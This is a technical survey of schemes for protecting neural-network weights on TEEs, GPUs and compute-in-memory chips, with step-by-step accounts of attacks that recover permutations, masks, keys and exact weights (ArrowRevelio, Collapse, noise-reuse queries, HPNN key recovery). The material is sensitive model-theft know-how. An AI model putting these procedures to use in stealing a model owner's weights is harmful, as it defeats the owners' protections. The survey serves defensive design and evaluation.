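The TEE performed less than 0.1% of the model's arithmetic. That figure doesn't include preparing the noise, which Li and colleagues expected the owner or the TEE to do in advance. They didn't measure actual delays. They relied on the number of possible orders, $d!$ for $d$ channels, to rule out guessing the right one. All five models were derived from public models, but none of their attackers compared the locked weights with the public versions.

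### Finding the order in a public model

Companies often fine-tune a public model on their own data because this is much cheaper than training one from scratch. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little. *Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) presented an attack called ArrowMatch, which uses this small change to recover the secret order.

The attack treats each row or column of a weight matrix as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. Reordering the rows moves the arrows to other places in the list, and scaling a row makes its arrow longer or shorter, but neither changes the direction in which an arrow points. The attacker measures how well two directions agree by the cosine of the angle between them:

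$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The cosine between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose a public model has the rows A = (4, 1, −2), B = (−1, 3, 2) and C = (2, −2, 3). The owner fine-tunes A to (4.1, 0.8, −2.1), doubles it and stores it in an unknown place as (8.2, 1.6, −4.2). The stored row's cosine is 0.999 with A, −0.34 with B and 0.02 with C, so the attacker can match it to A.

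Real rows are much longer, which helps the attacker. Two unrelated rows of $d$ weights typically have a cosine similarity of magnitude about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.016 for 4,096 weights, so the correct match stands out. A wider layer has more possible orders, but its rows are also easier to recognise.

Once the rows are back in order, the attacker has the owner's fine-tuned weights, apart from any scaling. ArrowMatch corrects the scaling by adjusting the lengths of the weight vectors, using a small set of data labelled by querying the model. It worked on five kinds of lightweight protection, all of which left the vectors' directions unchanged.

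### ArrowCloak adds a shared mask

Wang and colleagues proposed a replacement, ArrowCloak, which changes the directions as well. It works on the columns of a weight matrix. The owner adds up randomly chosen multiples of the columns to get one mask vector $v$, and then stores each column $w_i$ as

$$\bar w_i=p_i\,w_i+q_i\,v$$

with a secret scale $p_i$ and a secret amount of mask $q_i$, before shuffling the columns. The TEE can undo this cheaply. The mask adds $q_i(x\cdot v)$ to each output, so the TEE calculates $x\cdot v$ once and subtracts the right multiple from every output. In its designers' tests, ArrowCloak reduced ArrowMatch to nearly the black-box level.

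ArrowCloak's designers also argued that recovering the weights was as hard as Learning with Errors, a problem that underlies much modern cryptography. The problem is to solve a set of equations that each contain a small random error, using arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed number. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues rejected this argument in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (August 2026). To show that breaking ArrowCloak is as hard, the designers would have to prove that any method for breaking it could also solve Learning with Errors. Instead, they only rewrote ArrowCloak's equations in the same form. This proves nothing about difficulty, because equations without errors are easy to solve and can also be written in that form, with every error set to zero.

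A flawed proof doesn't necessarily mean an insecure scheme, so Liu and colleagues looked for an attack too. Their method, ArrowRevelio, exploits the fact that every column contains some of the same mask:

1. Find the direction in which the stored columns vary most. The mask is a sum of many columns and therefore long, so this is almost exactly the direction of $v$.
2. Remove that direction from the stored columns and from the public model's columns. With 768 dimensions, 767 are left for comparison.
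3. Match the columns by cosine, choosing the one-to-one pairing with the highest total.
4. Estimate each column's scale and amount of mask by comparing it with its public partner, and undo both.

Shuffling the columns doesn't affect the first step, because the direction of greatest variation is the same whatever their order. Liu and colleagues' estimate of the mask's direction was off by at most 0.032 degrees in the three language and image classifiers they examined most closely.

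ArrowRevelio recovered 99.92% to 100% of the order on six combinations of model and task, including image segmentation and image generation. The recovered classifiers gave the same answer as the originals on 94% to 99.5% of test inputs, and their accuracy differed by at most 1.59 percentage points. The attack needed no queries, labelled data or fine-tuning, and took about 12 seconds on BERT, a language model with 110 million weights.

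An obvious fix is to use more mask directions, so that the attacker has to remove more of each column. Liu and colleagues tested this on BERT with the film reviews. The last column of the table compares the TEE's extra arithmetic with the arithmetic needed to run all the protected multiplications inside it.

| Mask directions | Order recovered | Agreement with the original | TEE arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
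| 1 | 100% | 99.54% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 100% | 95.53% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 100% | 90.02% | 25% |
| 256 | 100% | 74.43% | 50% |
| 512 | 99.98% | 48.05% | 100% |

With 512 directions, the stolen model agrees with the original about half the time, which is chance level for a task with two answers. But at that setting, the TEE does as much work as it would without the GPU. The attacker also still knows the order, and Liu and colleagues didn't test how much fine-tuning could repair the stolen model.

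### Four operations with one weakness

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, showed in September 2026 that seven published schemes use only four operations between them. They permute columns, scale columns, change a few individual weights, or add a low-rank mask, which is a mask built from a few shared directions like ArrowCloak's. Any combination of these can be written as

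$$\widetilde W=(W+S+L)\,D\,\Pi$$

where $S$ changes a few weights, $L$ is the low-rank mask, $D$ scales the columns and $\Pi$ permutes them. A designer who piles up more layers of the same operations therefore gets nothing new.

All four methods leave most of the information about the columns' directions intact. Permuting and scaling don't change a column's direction, and changing a few weights barely changes it. A low-rank mask hides only the part of each column that lies in the mask's few directions.

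Zhou and colleagues turned this into an attack called Collapse. Many of these systems regularly change their keys, so over time an attacker sees the same weights under several different masks and orders. Collapse first finds which columns correspond. The attacker takes $k$ columns from each of two versions and counts how many independent directions they contain together. If each mask has $r$ directions and both sets come from the same $k$ underlying columns, the count is $k+2r$, which is 36 for 32 columns and $r=2$. If ten of the columns differ, the count rises to 46. The attacker can line up the two versions by swapping columns until the count reaches its minimum.

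An attacker with four aligned versions can calculate the masks and remove them. They then match the columns to those of the public model by direction, guess which individual weights the owner changed, and fine-tune the result on at most 1% of the usual amount of data.

The table gives accuracies averaged over ten combinations of model and task. The black-box attacker fine-tuned the public model on the same small amount of data. NNSplitter changes about 0.002% of the weights, TSQP scales them, and LoRO adds a low-rank mask.

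| Protection | Accuracy of the stolen model |
|---|---|
| None | 91.11% |
| NNSplitter | 90.54% |
| LoRO | 90.63% |
| TSQP | 90.53% |
| TransLinkGuard | 90.59% |
| ArrowCloak | 90.33% |
| All four operations together | 89.97% |
| Black-box reference | 62.51% |

These tests covered how each scheme alters its weight matrices, not the complete systems. Zhou and colleagues ran each test only once, but the gap of about 28 percentage points is much too large for that to matter. An attacker who used TransLinkGuard's locked weights without restoring their order reached only 41%, which is worse than ignoring the weights. This helps explain why the designers' tests looked so good, because their attackers trained from weights in the wrong order. Xiong (2025), in *LoRO*, had likewise reported a relative stealing accuracy of 0.94, against at least 3.37 for earlier methods.

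Changing the keys more often can weaken schemes that use masks, because each change gives the attacker another version to compare. If a scheme only permutes, the attacker sees the same columns in a new order and learns nothing more about them, but one version was already enough to match them to a public model.

### Noise that the TEE uses again

A model trained from scratch has no public version for an attacker to use, but the TEE's noise can still reveal the permutation. In TransLinkGuard, the TEE must subtract $mW_b$ after every multiplication. In *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) found that doing this with fresh noise would make a user wait 187 seconds for the first token of LLaMA-3 8B's reply to a 128-token prompt.

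A practical system would probably prepare a few noise vectors $n_1,\dots,n_K$ in advance, together with their products $n_iW_b$. For each request, the TEE would mix them with random coefficients:

$$m=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\alpha_i n_i,\qquad mW_b=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\alpha_i\,(n_iW_b)$$

With $K=10$, the wait falls to 3.61 seconds, but the noise spans only ten independent directions, however many coefficients the TEE draws.

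An example with three channels and one noise vector shows how an attacker exploits this. The attacker controls the GPU and sends the TEE zeros in place of real data. The TEE returns only noise, such as (3, 6, 6) and then (7, 14, 14), which is always a multiple of (1, 2, 2). Next the attacker sends (1, 0, 0) and receives (5, 11, 10). This is $5\times(1,2,2)+(0,1,0)$, so the TEE has moved the first channel to second place. Repeating this for the other channels reveals the whole order.

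With ten noise vectors, the attacker needs about ten queries of all zeros and then one query per channel, or 14,346 queries for a layer of LLaMA-3 8B. Saini and colleagues recovered the secret permutation of one such layer in about 6.2 minutes. At that rate, all 32 layers would take a little over three hours. A layer of the 405-billion-weight LLaMA-3.1 took about 101 minutes. The reconstructed 8B model solved 82.34% of a set of school mathematics problems, the same share as the original. It ran 13 times faster than the protected version because it no longer used the TEE.

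Saini and colleagues attacked a simulation of a TransLinkGuard-like system. The design by Li and colleagues doesn't require the TEE to reuse noise, so the attack applies only to versions that do. Using more noise vectors slowed the attack but didn't stop it, and neither did mixing a random selection of them each time. A TEE with 128 MB of memory can hold at most 56 noise vectors per layer.

Noise that the TEE uses only once would prevent the attack, but it takes a lot of storage. For LLaMA-3 8B, one noise vector and its product contain 18,432 numbers, or about 74 kilobytes. Every token needs a new pair in each of the 32 layers, or about 2.4 megabytes in total, so a thousand-token reply would use 2.4 gigabytes. The owner could store the pairs in encrypted form outside the TEE, but would have to keep supplying new ones.

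This attacker has to send made-up data, whereas ArrowRevelio and Collapse require only observation. Some systems try to detect tampering by the GPU by mixing in test inputs whose answers the TEE already knows. Saini and colleagues found that two of them, Soter and TSQP, also build these tests from a fixed set of vectors. An attacker can therefore learn to recognise the tests, answer them correctly and tamper with the other results.

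### Mixing columns and hiding shared parts

Zhou and colleagues also proposed two other operations. One replaces pairs of columns with mixtures of them, so that no stored column points in the same direction as an original column. For example, the owner might store $w_1+3w_2$ and $2w_1+7w_2$. The GPU's outputs are then mixed in the same proportions, and the TEE can recover the output for $w_1$ by taking seven times the first mixed output minus three times the second. The other operation mixes the rows as well, and the TEE adjusts the inputs to match.

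With both operations added, models stolen by Collapse averaged 62.23% accuracy, the same as the black-box reference, but individual results varied. On film reviews, the smaller of two Qwen models reached 66.94%, compared with a reference of 51.17%, while a stolen image classifier fell well below its reference. When the stolen model is worse, an attacker can discard the locked weights and fine-tune the public model instead. An attacker who took the better result each time would average about 66%, slightly above the reference.

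Zhou and colleagues tested the new operations only against the existing version of Collapse, not one adapted to them, and they don't claim that the operations are secure in general. Column mixing alone looks vulnerable to an adapted attack. A matrix with 768 columns has fewer than 300,000 pairs of columns, so an attacker could search for the two public columns whose mixture best reproduces each stored column. Mixing the rows as well makes that comparison much harder, and nobody has yet shown whether a more sophisticated attack can overcome it.

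The new operations are about as slow as ArrowCloak. In a prototype, one layer of BERT took 903 milliseconds with them and 923 with ArrowCloak. The GPU's multiplications took about five and six of those milliseconds, respectively, and the rest went to work in the TEE and moving data in and out of it. The prototype ran in Python, so a commercial product should be faster. Even so, a designer can't judge the delay from the TEE's share of the arithmetic, which was the only measure of overhead that Li and colleagues reported.

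*MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, January 2026) takes a different approach for convolutional networks. Its scheme, ConvShatter, subtracts a secret combination of random filters from each real filter. The GPU receives the remainders, the random filters and some decoys, with both their order and their channels shuffled. It applies every filter to the input, and the TEE combines the results that belong together. Zheng and colleagues report that stolen models do no better than random guessing. In the abstract, they also claim 16% less overhead than comparable schemes, but the number still has a note beside it to replace it with the real value, so the figure is unreliable.

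To save time, ConvShatter subtracts the same combination from every filter in a layer. This resembles ArrowCloak's shared mask and may have a similar weakness. If two weights are 7 and 4 and the owner subtracts 10 from both, the stored values are −3 and −6, which still differ by 3. Any two stored filters therefore differ by the same amount as the originals, apart from the order of the channels. An attacker could compare these differences with those in a public model, though they would also have to identify the decoys and recover two unknown orders. A reviewer should try this attack before relying on the scheme.

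*SLIM*, by Wang, Guan and colleagues, describes existing methods as either secure but slowed down by frequent exchanges with the TEE, or efficient but insecure. It proposes a framework intended to be both secure and efficient.

### Public relatives of a chip's model

A permutation hides the order of the weights but not their values, whether the model is on a crossbar or a GPU. If a laboratory can read the crossbar's cells and has a related public model, it can recover the order without a key, an unlocked chip or any labelled images. It would then have the owner's fine-tuned model. The thief that DualSecure is meant to stop can't do this, because they see only the model's answers and have no stored weights to compare with the public model's.

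Consider a convolutional layer with 128 input channels, 128 output channels and three-by-three filters. Each input channel has 1,152 weights, so the cosine between unrelated channels is typically about 0.03 in size. Now suppose that fine-tuning, imperfect cells and measurement errors change the weights at random by an amount $s$ times their typical size. The cosine between a stored channel and its public version is then about

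$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+s^{2}}}$$

Even if the changes are as large as the weights ($s=1$), the cosine is 0.71. So a laboratory can recover the order from inaccurate readings, and a little extra training by the owner won't reliably hide it.

Locks that permute both rows and columns, such as TDPP, make matching harder because the weights within each row are also out of order. The laboratory could sort each row's weights by size before comparing rows, since the sorted list is the same whatever the column order. Different rows can have similar sorted lists, so this would be less reliable. But a few confident matches would reveal part of the column order and make the remaining rows easier to match. Nobody seems to have published a test of this on a chip.

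The public model has to be the one the locked model was derived from. When Liu and colleagues compared a locked GPT-2 with its public original, they recovered the whole channel order. When they used an independently trained GPT-2 instead, they recovered 0.09% of it, which is no better than chance. Networks that start from different random weights end up with their channels in unrelated orders, even if they have the same architecture and do the same job. For the same reason, a surrogate trained from a random start on a chip's answers wouldn't help unscramble the chip's weights.

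An owner who wants to lock a chip against a laboratory should therefore find out where the model's weights came from. Public starting weights are the obvious danger, but an earlier, unlocked version of the product or a leaked development copy would work just as well for the laboratory. Training the whole model from random weights removes the reference but takes more data and computing time.

Giving only the locked layer random starting weights and training it in place might be enough, but nobody appears to have tested this. The layers around it would still resemble the public model, so training could bring the locked layer back towards its public version. The owner can check by running the matching attack on the finished weights and counting how many channels it puts in the right place. On a small network, the attack takes seconds.

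## Comparing permutation with other ways to deny correct answers

Permuting a layer moves its weights without changing their values, so a laboratory with a related public model can recognise the channels. Other methods change the values, encrypt them, or tie them to a single chip. To compare these methods, a designer needs to know whether each one gives wrong answers to people without the key, whether it hides the stored weights, whether it limits what a key holder can do, how much overhead it adds, and which attacks have succeeded against it.

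### Flipping the stored bits

Zou and colleagues describe a 2021 chip called Secure-RRAM that flips some of its stored bits. The owner combines each weight bit $w$ with a key bit $k$ by XOR, which flips $w$ when $k$ is 1. The chip stores the result $w_e$ and its opposite $\hat w_e$ in two cells of the same column. It then decodes on the input side, by choosing which of the two cells receives the input $x$:

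$$x\,w=(x\,k)\,\hat w_e+(x\,\hat k)\,w_e$$

where $\hat k$ is the opposite of $k$. If $k$ is 0, the input goes to $w_e$, which equals $w$. If $k$ is 1, the input goes to $\hat w_e$, which again equals $w$.

Suppose the weights are 1, 0 and 1 and the key is 1, 1 and 0, so the chip stores 0, 1 and 1 beside their opposites. For the inputs 1, 0 and 1, the key holder gets the correct sum, 2, but someone who sets every key bit to 0 gets 1.

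The array still does all its arithmetic in place, but it needs twice as many cells, and each cell can hold only one bit. Each input drives a whole row, so all the weights in a row share a key bit. An array with 128 inputs therefore has a 128-bit key, and a random key matches half of those bits on average.

Nobody appears to have published an attack on this encoding, but attackers have exploited the same structure elsewhere. The bit-by-bit search that Basak and colleagues ran on a column-swapping lock produced a model that scored 93%, against 96% for the original. A designer should try the same search on an XOR key. A laboratory with a related public model might not need to search, because it could check whether each stored row mostly agrees or mostly disagrees with the public model's bits.

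A cheaper variant flips whole columns. It stores secretly chosen columns as their one's complement, meaning that every bit is reversed. For a $b$-bit weight $w_i$, the stored value is $\bar w_i=2^b-1-w_i$, so the chip can recover the correct sum with one subtraction:

$$\sum_i x_i w_i=(2^b-1)\sum_i x_i-\sum_i x_i\bar w_i$$

With four-bit weights 3 and 9 and inputs 2 and 1, the correct sum is 15. The chip stores each weight subtracted from 15, as 12 and 6, which give 30. It recovers the correct sum by multiplying the sum of the inputs, 3, by 15 and subtracting 30: $15\times3-30=15$. The sum of the inputs is the same for every column, so the chip calculates it only once. The key has one bit per column.

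Some chips represent a weight as the difference between two cells, $p-n$. If the owner flips every bit in both cells, the weight becomes $n-p$, so doing this to a whole column only changes the column's sign. The laboratory then needs to find one unknown sign per column, which is nearly the same problem as breaking HPNN, a better-known lock.

### Training the network around a key

Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava (2020), in *Hardware-Assisted Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Models*, proposed HPNN, short for Hardware Protected Neural Network. The owner picks some of the network's neurons and gives each one a key bit. If the bit is 1, the hardware reverses the sign of the neuron's weighted sum before the nonlinear step:

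$$z=(-1)^{k}\,(w\cdot x+b)$$

where $b$ is a constant that the neuron adds. The owner trains the network with these reversals in place and can then publish the weights openly, because only authorised hardware contains the key. Chakraborty and colleagues reported accuracy drops of 73 to 80% for unauthorised users, and found the lock robust against fine-tuning.

In 2024, Li, Zhao and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Security of Logic Locking on Deep Neural Networks*, recovered the whole key in every network they tried. Their attacker has the published weights and can query an unlocked device. The attack uses the nonlinear step, which replaces negative values with zero:

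1. Choose a neuron and use the published weights to find an input for which its sum is exactly zero. The neuron's own key bit doesn't affect this input, because reversing the sign of zero changes nothing.
2. Move the input slightly, in a direction that raises this neuron's sum and leaves the others in its layer unchanged.
3. Query the device. If its output changes, the neuron passed the positive sum on, so the key bit is 0.
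4. Move the other way. If the output changes now, the hardware reversed the sign, so the key bit is 1.
5. Repeat for the other neurons, then go on to the next layer.

For example, a neuron that computes $2x-3$ has a sum of zero at $x=1.5$. At $x=1.6$ the sum is 0.2. With a key bit of 0 the neuron outputs 0.2, and with a key bit of 1 it outputs zero.

Sometimes no direction changes just one neuron, for instance when a layer is wider than the one before it. In these cases, Li and colleagues replace the unknown key bits with adjustable numbers between −1 and 1 and train them to match the device's answers. To check the result, they calculate where neurons in the next layer should switch on and test whether the device's output bends there.

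| Network and task | Key bits | Accuracy with right key | Accuracy with random wrong keys | Queries used | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | 128 | 98.1% | 7.5% | 444 | 0.35 seconds |
| LeNet, digits | 128 | 99.0% | 16.4% | 1,464 | 10 seconds |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 196 | 95.2% | 94.9% | 122,744 | 21 minutes |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 196 | 98.9% | 98.0% | 95,808 | 1.9 hours |

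On the two larger networks, a thief wouldn't need the attack, because a random key already gave almost full accuracy. Reversing a couple of hundred neurons probably has little effect in a network with so many. A channel shuffle works better here because it misdirects whole feature maps. Shuffling one layer was enough to ruin the eight-layer classifier of Huang and colleagues.

An attacker could in principle use Li and colleagues' check on the next layer to test a guessed channel order without labelled pictures, although Li and colleagues did not attack a permutation themselves. The attacker would need the stored weights and an unlocked device, so a thief with only a locked chip could not use the check.

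### Encrypting only the most influential weights

An owner can also spoil a network by changing very few weights. In 2019, Cai, Chen and colleagues, in *Enabling Secure in-Memory Neural Network Computing by Sparse Fast Gradient Encryption*, chose those weights by their gradient, which measures how quickly the network's error rises as a weight changes. They took the weights with the largest gradients in each layer and moved each one a small distance $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the error:

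$$\tilde w=w+\varepsilon\cdot\operatorname{sign}\!\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}\right)$$

The key lists the position of each changed weight and the direction of the change. If the owner raised a weight from 0.30 to 0.40, the chip subtracts 0.10 before using it.

Changing at most 20 weights per layer reduced the ImageNet accuracy of ResNet-101, a 101-layer classifier, from 77.38% to 0.144%, close to the 0.1% expected from guessing. The changes were small enough to keep the weights within their ordinary range, so an attacker can't find them by looking for unusual values. Cai and colleagues also repeated the gradient search on the encrypted model. The 1,000 weights with the largest gradients in each layer included 14% of the changed weights in ResNet-101, but 41% in another network, VGG-16.

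The key is long for such a small number of weights. Each entry takes about 30 bits, so the key for ResNet-101 needs roughly 60,000 bits, whereas the order of 128 channels takes 896.

Decrypting the first layer delays the start by only one to four microseconds. Wear is a bigger problem, because the chip rewrites every changed weight twice per picture, once to decrypt it and once to encrypt it again. Cai and colleagues say such cells last for a million to ten billion writes. At ten pictures a second, the weakest cells would wear out in about 14 hours and the best would last nearly 16 years. Cai and colleagues suggest using the method for tasks that run only occasionally, such as face recognition on a phone, or spreading the writes over the whole memory.

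*SNNGX* avoids the rewriting. It encrypts between 0.00005% and 0.016% of the weight bits in spiking networks, which communicate by brief pulses, and its circuit decrypts those bits as part of the calculation.

Cai and colleagues' chip decrypts one layer at a time, so most of the model stays encrypted while it runs. Zou and colleagues object that an attacker could use the chip's power consumption to tell when a layer is decrypted, then cut the power, and the non-volatile cells would keep the decrypted values. An attacker who could restart the device and repeat this for each layer would get the whole model.

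Fine-tuning is probably the greater danger, because more than 99.9% of the weights are still correct. Cai and colleagues did not test it, and the threat model of *SNNGX* assumes that attackers can't retrain. SCCH (2024), an Austrian software research centre, calls fine-tuning a major threat to partially encrypted models. The Collapse attack supports this, since it restored almost full accuracy to a model in which only a few weights had been changed. A channel shuffle also leaves the weights intact, but it puts a whole layer in the wrong order, so an attacker has more to repair.

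### Encrypting all the memory

Ordinary processors can encrypt every weight with a standard cipher, because they fetch weights from memory before using them. *Preventing DNN Model IP Theft via Hardware Obfuscation* (Goldstein, Patil and colleagues, 2021) outlines such a system for the neural processing units in phones. A model often doesn't fit in the chip's own memory. ResNet-50, for instance, takes about 98 MB, while Tesla's self-driving chip has 32 MB. The rest of the model has to travel over connections an attacker can probe, so the chip encrypts everything it sends to external memory.

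The cipher has to keep up with memory that delivers more than 80 gigabits a second. Goldstein and colleagues cite an AES circuit that reaches about 150 gigabits a second but takes up a lot of chip area. A lighter cipher, PRINCE, needs a circuit 14 to 16 times smaller.

Memory encryption hides the weights' values as well as their order, so an attacker who reads the external memory has nothing to compare with a public model. It gives less protection on a compute-in-memory chip, which has to decrypt the weights into its crossbars before using them. Encryption also doesn't deny anyone correct answers by itself, because a stolen phone that can decrypt its own model works for the thief unless it first needs a secret from its user.

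Goldstein and colleagues combine encryption with a lock that swaps filters, rows and columns, with each key bit controlling one swap. They wanted the locked model to predict each class about as often as the original does, so that a thief wouldn't notice the lock. With 20 filter swaps and 108 row swaps, accuracy fell by only 18 to 35 percentage points, depending on the network. The locked model still gives many correct labels, so the lock is a poor defence against training a surrogate. In the designers' tests, a genetic search, which combines and mutates the best keys found so far, found a key that brought AlexNet within about four points of its full accuracy. The attacker had the whole validation set, more data than most thieves would have.

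### Isolating the whole model

Running the whole model in a TEE hides both the weights and the intermediate signals from the device's owner, so a related public model doesn't help an attacker. But it makes the model roughly fifty times slower, as noted earlier.

A confidential GPU avoids much of this problem by extending the isolation to the graphics processor. The computer's operating system can't read the GPU's working memory, and data is encrypted on its way to and from the GPU. The GPU can multiply ordinary weights at full speed, so the owner doesn't need a permutation to hide them. Most phones and small devices lack this hardware.

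The protection depends on how well the processor resists attack, so a designer should look up the physical and side-channel attacks published against that exact processor, especially if the attacker will own the device and can take as long as they like. Someone who defeats the isolation gets all the weights in their proper order. Customers also receive correct answers, although the isolated code can limit their number of queries.

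### Weights that suit only one chip

In the other half of DualSecure, which needs no key, Huang and colleagues tune each model to the errors of one chip's converters. A converter compares a current with reference levels, and slight differences between its transistors shift those levels. The shifts stay the same over time but vary from chip to chip, and nobody can copy them.

Huang and colleagues chose a *successive-approximation* converter because it makes such errors larger, whereas most engineers try to keep them small. This converter uses the same circuit for every comparison, so its errors are all in the same direction. A five-bit *flash* converter has 31 comparison circuits, whose errors partly cancel. Huang and colleagues also adjusted the size of the transistors. Smaller transistors vary more, which degrades cloned models but also makes the legitimate one harder to tune. Weights with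 more bits tolerate the errors better, so they protect the model less.

Cloned weights still scored 40 to 70% on other chips, and even 40% is four times as good as guessing among ten classes. The cloner in this test only programs the stolen weights into the new chip, but a real one could also try tuning them to that chip, as the owner does. A cloner who still had the original chip could use it to label the pictures for tuning. A designer should test clones tuned this way before relying on the lower scores.

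Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a thief could still sell the weights as software. Zou and colleagues add that retraining a model for every chip takes time and may not be practical. The method also does not stop a thief from using the stolen chip itself, because the weights suit that chip, so DualSecure needs the channel shuffle as well.

### Memory cells that drift

Yang and colleagues limit how many correct answers a thief can collect. Each time their chip reads a memristor, the voltage changes the cell's resistance slightly, and after enough queries the stored weights are wrong. A base station sends authorised users encrypted training data, which the chip uses to restore the weights, but a captured drone no longer gets this data.

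The drift has to be slow at first, so that honest users get good answers, and then speed up. Yang and colleagues designed the circuit to do this. On a small digit-recognition task, the error rate stayed below 20% for the first 100 queries, then rose above 70% before the 200th. In a simpler design, the error rate climbed gradually to about 60% over 500 queries.

Yang and colleagues also trained surrogates on the answers, giving the attacker the original training inputs and the most suitable type of model. The best surrogate reached 78.5% accuracy, compared with 85.4% for the simpler design. Training on later answers made the surrogates worse, so the attacker has to know when to stop. The researchers regard this as a serious obstacle, but an attacker with a few labelled pictures could find the best stopping point by testing the surrogate on them during training. Yang and colleagues also considered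 attackers who know about the drift and reorder their queries to slow it, and concluded that the defence still works.

A thief can get round the limit by stealing more devices. Nine freshly restored drones would give 900 mostly correct pairs. In Yang and colleagues' earlier test on an unprotected model, about that many pairs produced a copy with nearly 90% accuracy.

The limit means constant maintenance for the owner, because 100 queries take only ten seconds at ten queries a second. The designer can slow the drift by lowering the read voltage, but the thief then gets more correct answers too. Huang and colleagues point out that the method also needs large data transfers and a chip that can train a network as well as run it. Zou and colleagues describe a related 2021 design with far fewer cells to maintain, because it stores only the most important weights in unstable magnetic cells. These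 cells lose their contents quickly unless an authorised user keeps refreshing them.

Drifting cells and a keyed permutation protect against different kinds of theft. A thief gets no correct answers from a permuted chip that has lost its key, but can get unlimited correct answers from one captured while running, until its power fails. A chip with drifting cells gives about 100 correct answers in either case.

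Using both methods would close the gap, but DualSecure's shuffle array would not suit this combination. Zou and colleagues classify that array as suitable only for digital cells, and Yang and colleagues studied analogue ones. The circuits that hide row or column connections work with either type. A simpler option might be a counter that erases the permutation key after a set number of answers, so that the chip has to request it from the server again. Nobody appears to have tested such a counter, and the chip would have to protect it from tampering.

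### Restraining paying customers

None of these keys stops a customer from training a surrogate on correct answers. When Zou and colleagues list most weight-hiding methods as effective against authorised users too, they mean users who try to read the weights. They acknowledge that current defences against learning from answers work only on unauthorised users, and suggest looking for solutions in how owners train their models.

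An owner can give customers less information, for example by returning only labels. This made surrogates of the bird classifier much worse, but it made much less difference on the easier CIFAR-10 task. The owner could also add errors to the answers, but honest customers would get those errors too.

Monitoring queries doesn't make the answers worse, but it works only if the provider can see the traffic. Attackers respond by spreading their queries over many accounts, as the operators who copied Claude did.

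Some customers may want the exact weights instead of a model that behaves similarly. To recover them, an attacker looks for inputs at which a neuron switches on. The slope of the network's output changes there, and in the first layer the change is proportional to the neuron's weights. The attacker measures many such points, groups those that belong to the same neuron, and works through the network layer by layer.

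Giving less detailed answers doesn't reliably prevent copying. Rounding hides the small output differences that the original attack measures, but an adapted attack recovers models by taking larger steps between queries. In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues extended exact recovery to attackers who see only the labels.

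TraintoDefend, which Kurian and Aysu published in 2025, was the first defence designed specifically against exact recovery. It adds a penalty during training for differences between the weights of chosen pairs of neurons:

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\sum_{(i,j)}\lVert w_i-w_j\rVert^2$$

Here $L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary training loss and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Kurian and Aysu expected two neurons with similar weights to switch on together, so that an attacker would measure a mixture of them. Existing attacks failed to extract their models within 48 hours.

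In November 2026, Wu, Liu and colleagues found in *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* that this explanation was wrong. With small enough steps, none of the hundreds of thousands of probes per model switched more than one neuron in the protected layer. The old attack had failed because it grouped measurements from different neurons together. It assigned two measurements to the same neuron if ten of their 784 weights had matching proportions, which happens easily when neurons have similar weights. For example, a version that needed only three of four weights to match would confuse (1, 2, 3, 5) with (1, 2, 3, 9).

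Wu and colleagues replaced this rule with one that compares all the measured weights at once, as well as the constant each neuron adds. Recovery of the first layer rose from 0% to 100% on all six protected networks, with errors of at most about two parts in ten million. The networks were small digit models with 8 to 64 neurons per hidden layer, and the test covered only the protected layer. The defence created no other obstacle, so existing methods should be able to recover the remaining layers.

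TraintoDefend would not stop someone from training an ordinary surrogate, because its models answer correctly. A customer who can use exact recovery on an unlocked chip can also bypass a permutation, because the recovered weights are already in an order that works.

### The methods side by side

| Method | Wrong answers without the key? | Are the stored weights hidden? | Does it restrain a key holder? | Main cost | What has succeeded against it |
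|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel shuffle | Yes | Only their order | No | Under 10% more area for one layer | Matching to a public model, in software; fine-tuning of trained-in versions |
| XOR encoding | Yes | Yes, with one key bit per row | No | Twice the cells | Apparently untested |
| Complement columns | Yes | Yes, with one key bit per column | No | Possibly more precise converters | Apparently untested, but close to HPNN |
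| HPNN | In small networks; barely in two large ones | No, only the signs are secret | No | Training again for each new key | Full key recovery with an unlocked device |
| Selective encryption | Yes | All but a few are readable | No | Long key and cell wear | Fine-tuning with a public model, on a similar lock |
| Full memory encryption | Only if the key needs the user | Yes, except where the chip computes | No | Fast cipher circuit | Cutting the power at the right moment, described for crossbars |
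| Whole model in a TEE | Only if it needs the user | Yes | It can limit queries | About fifty-fold slowdown | Depends on the processor |
| Converter tuning | No key | No, but copies do worse on other chips | No | Tuning every chip | A thief can sell the weights as software |
| Drifting cells | After about 100 queries | No | No | Frequent restoration | Surrogate with 78.5% accuracy on an easy task |
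| Fewer details and query monitoring | No key | Only if the weights stay on a server | Partly | Less useful answers; staff to watch traffic | Many accounts; adapted recovery attacks |
| TraintoDefend | No key | It was meant to prevent exact recovery | No | Extra training penalty | Recovery of the whole protected layer |

### Choosing for a chip, a phone or an online service

For a chip that is sold, a channel shuffle is a good first choice if the main worry is lost or stolen devices. The chip should lose its key when the power goes off and need a secret from the user to get it back. Converter tuning combines well with the shuffle, because the shuffle denies correct answers to a thief and the tuning makes copied weights less useful in other chips.

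If a laboratory might read the cells, the designer should spend more on keeping them unreadable. Adding complement columns to the shuffle would prevent a direct comparison with a public model, but the laboratory could still compare the sizes of the weights and ignore their signs. If it would be disastrous for a customer to copy the model, the owner should not sell it on a chip that works offline.

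On a phone or PC, a small model can run entirely in a TEE if the delay is acceptable, and a larger one can use a confidential GPU if the customer has one. Encrypting the download and the memory is worthwhile in either case, because it keeps the weights from outsiders who intercept the download or probe the memory. A permutation adds little if the model descends from a public one. Combining several light disguises doesn't solve this, because Collapse defeated combinations too. A large model that is too valuable to lose should stay on a server.

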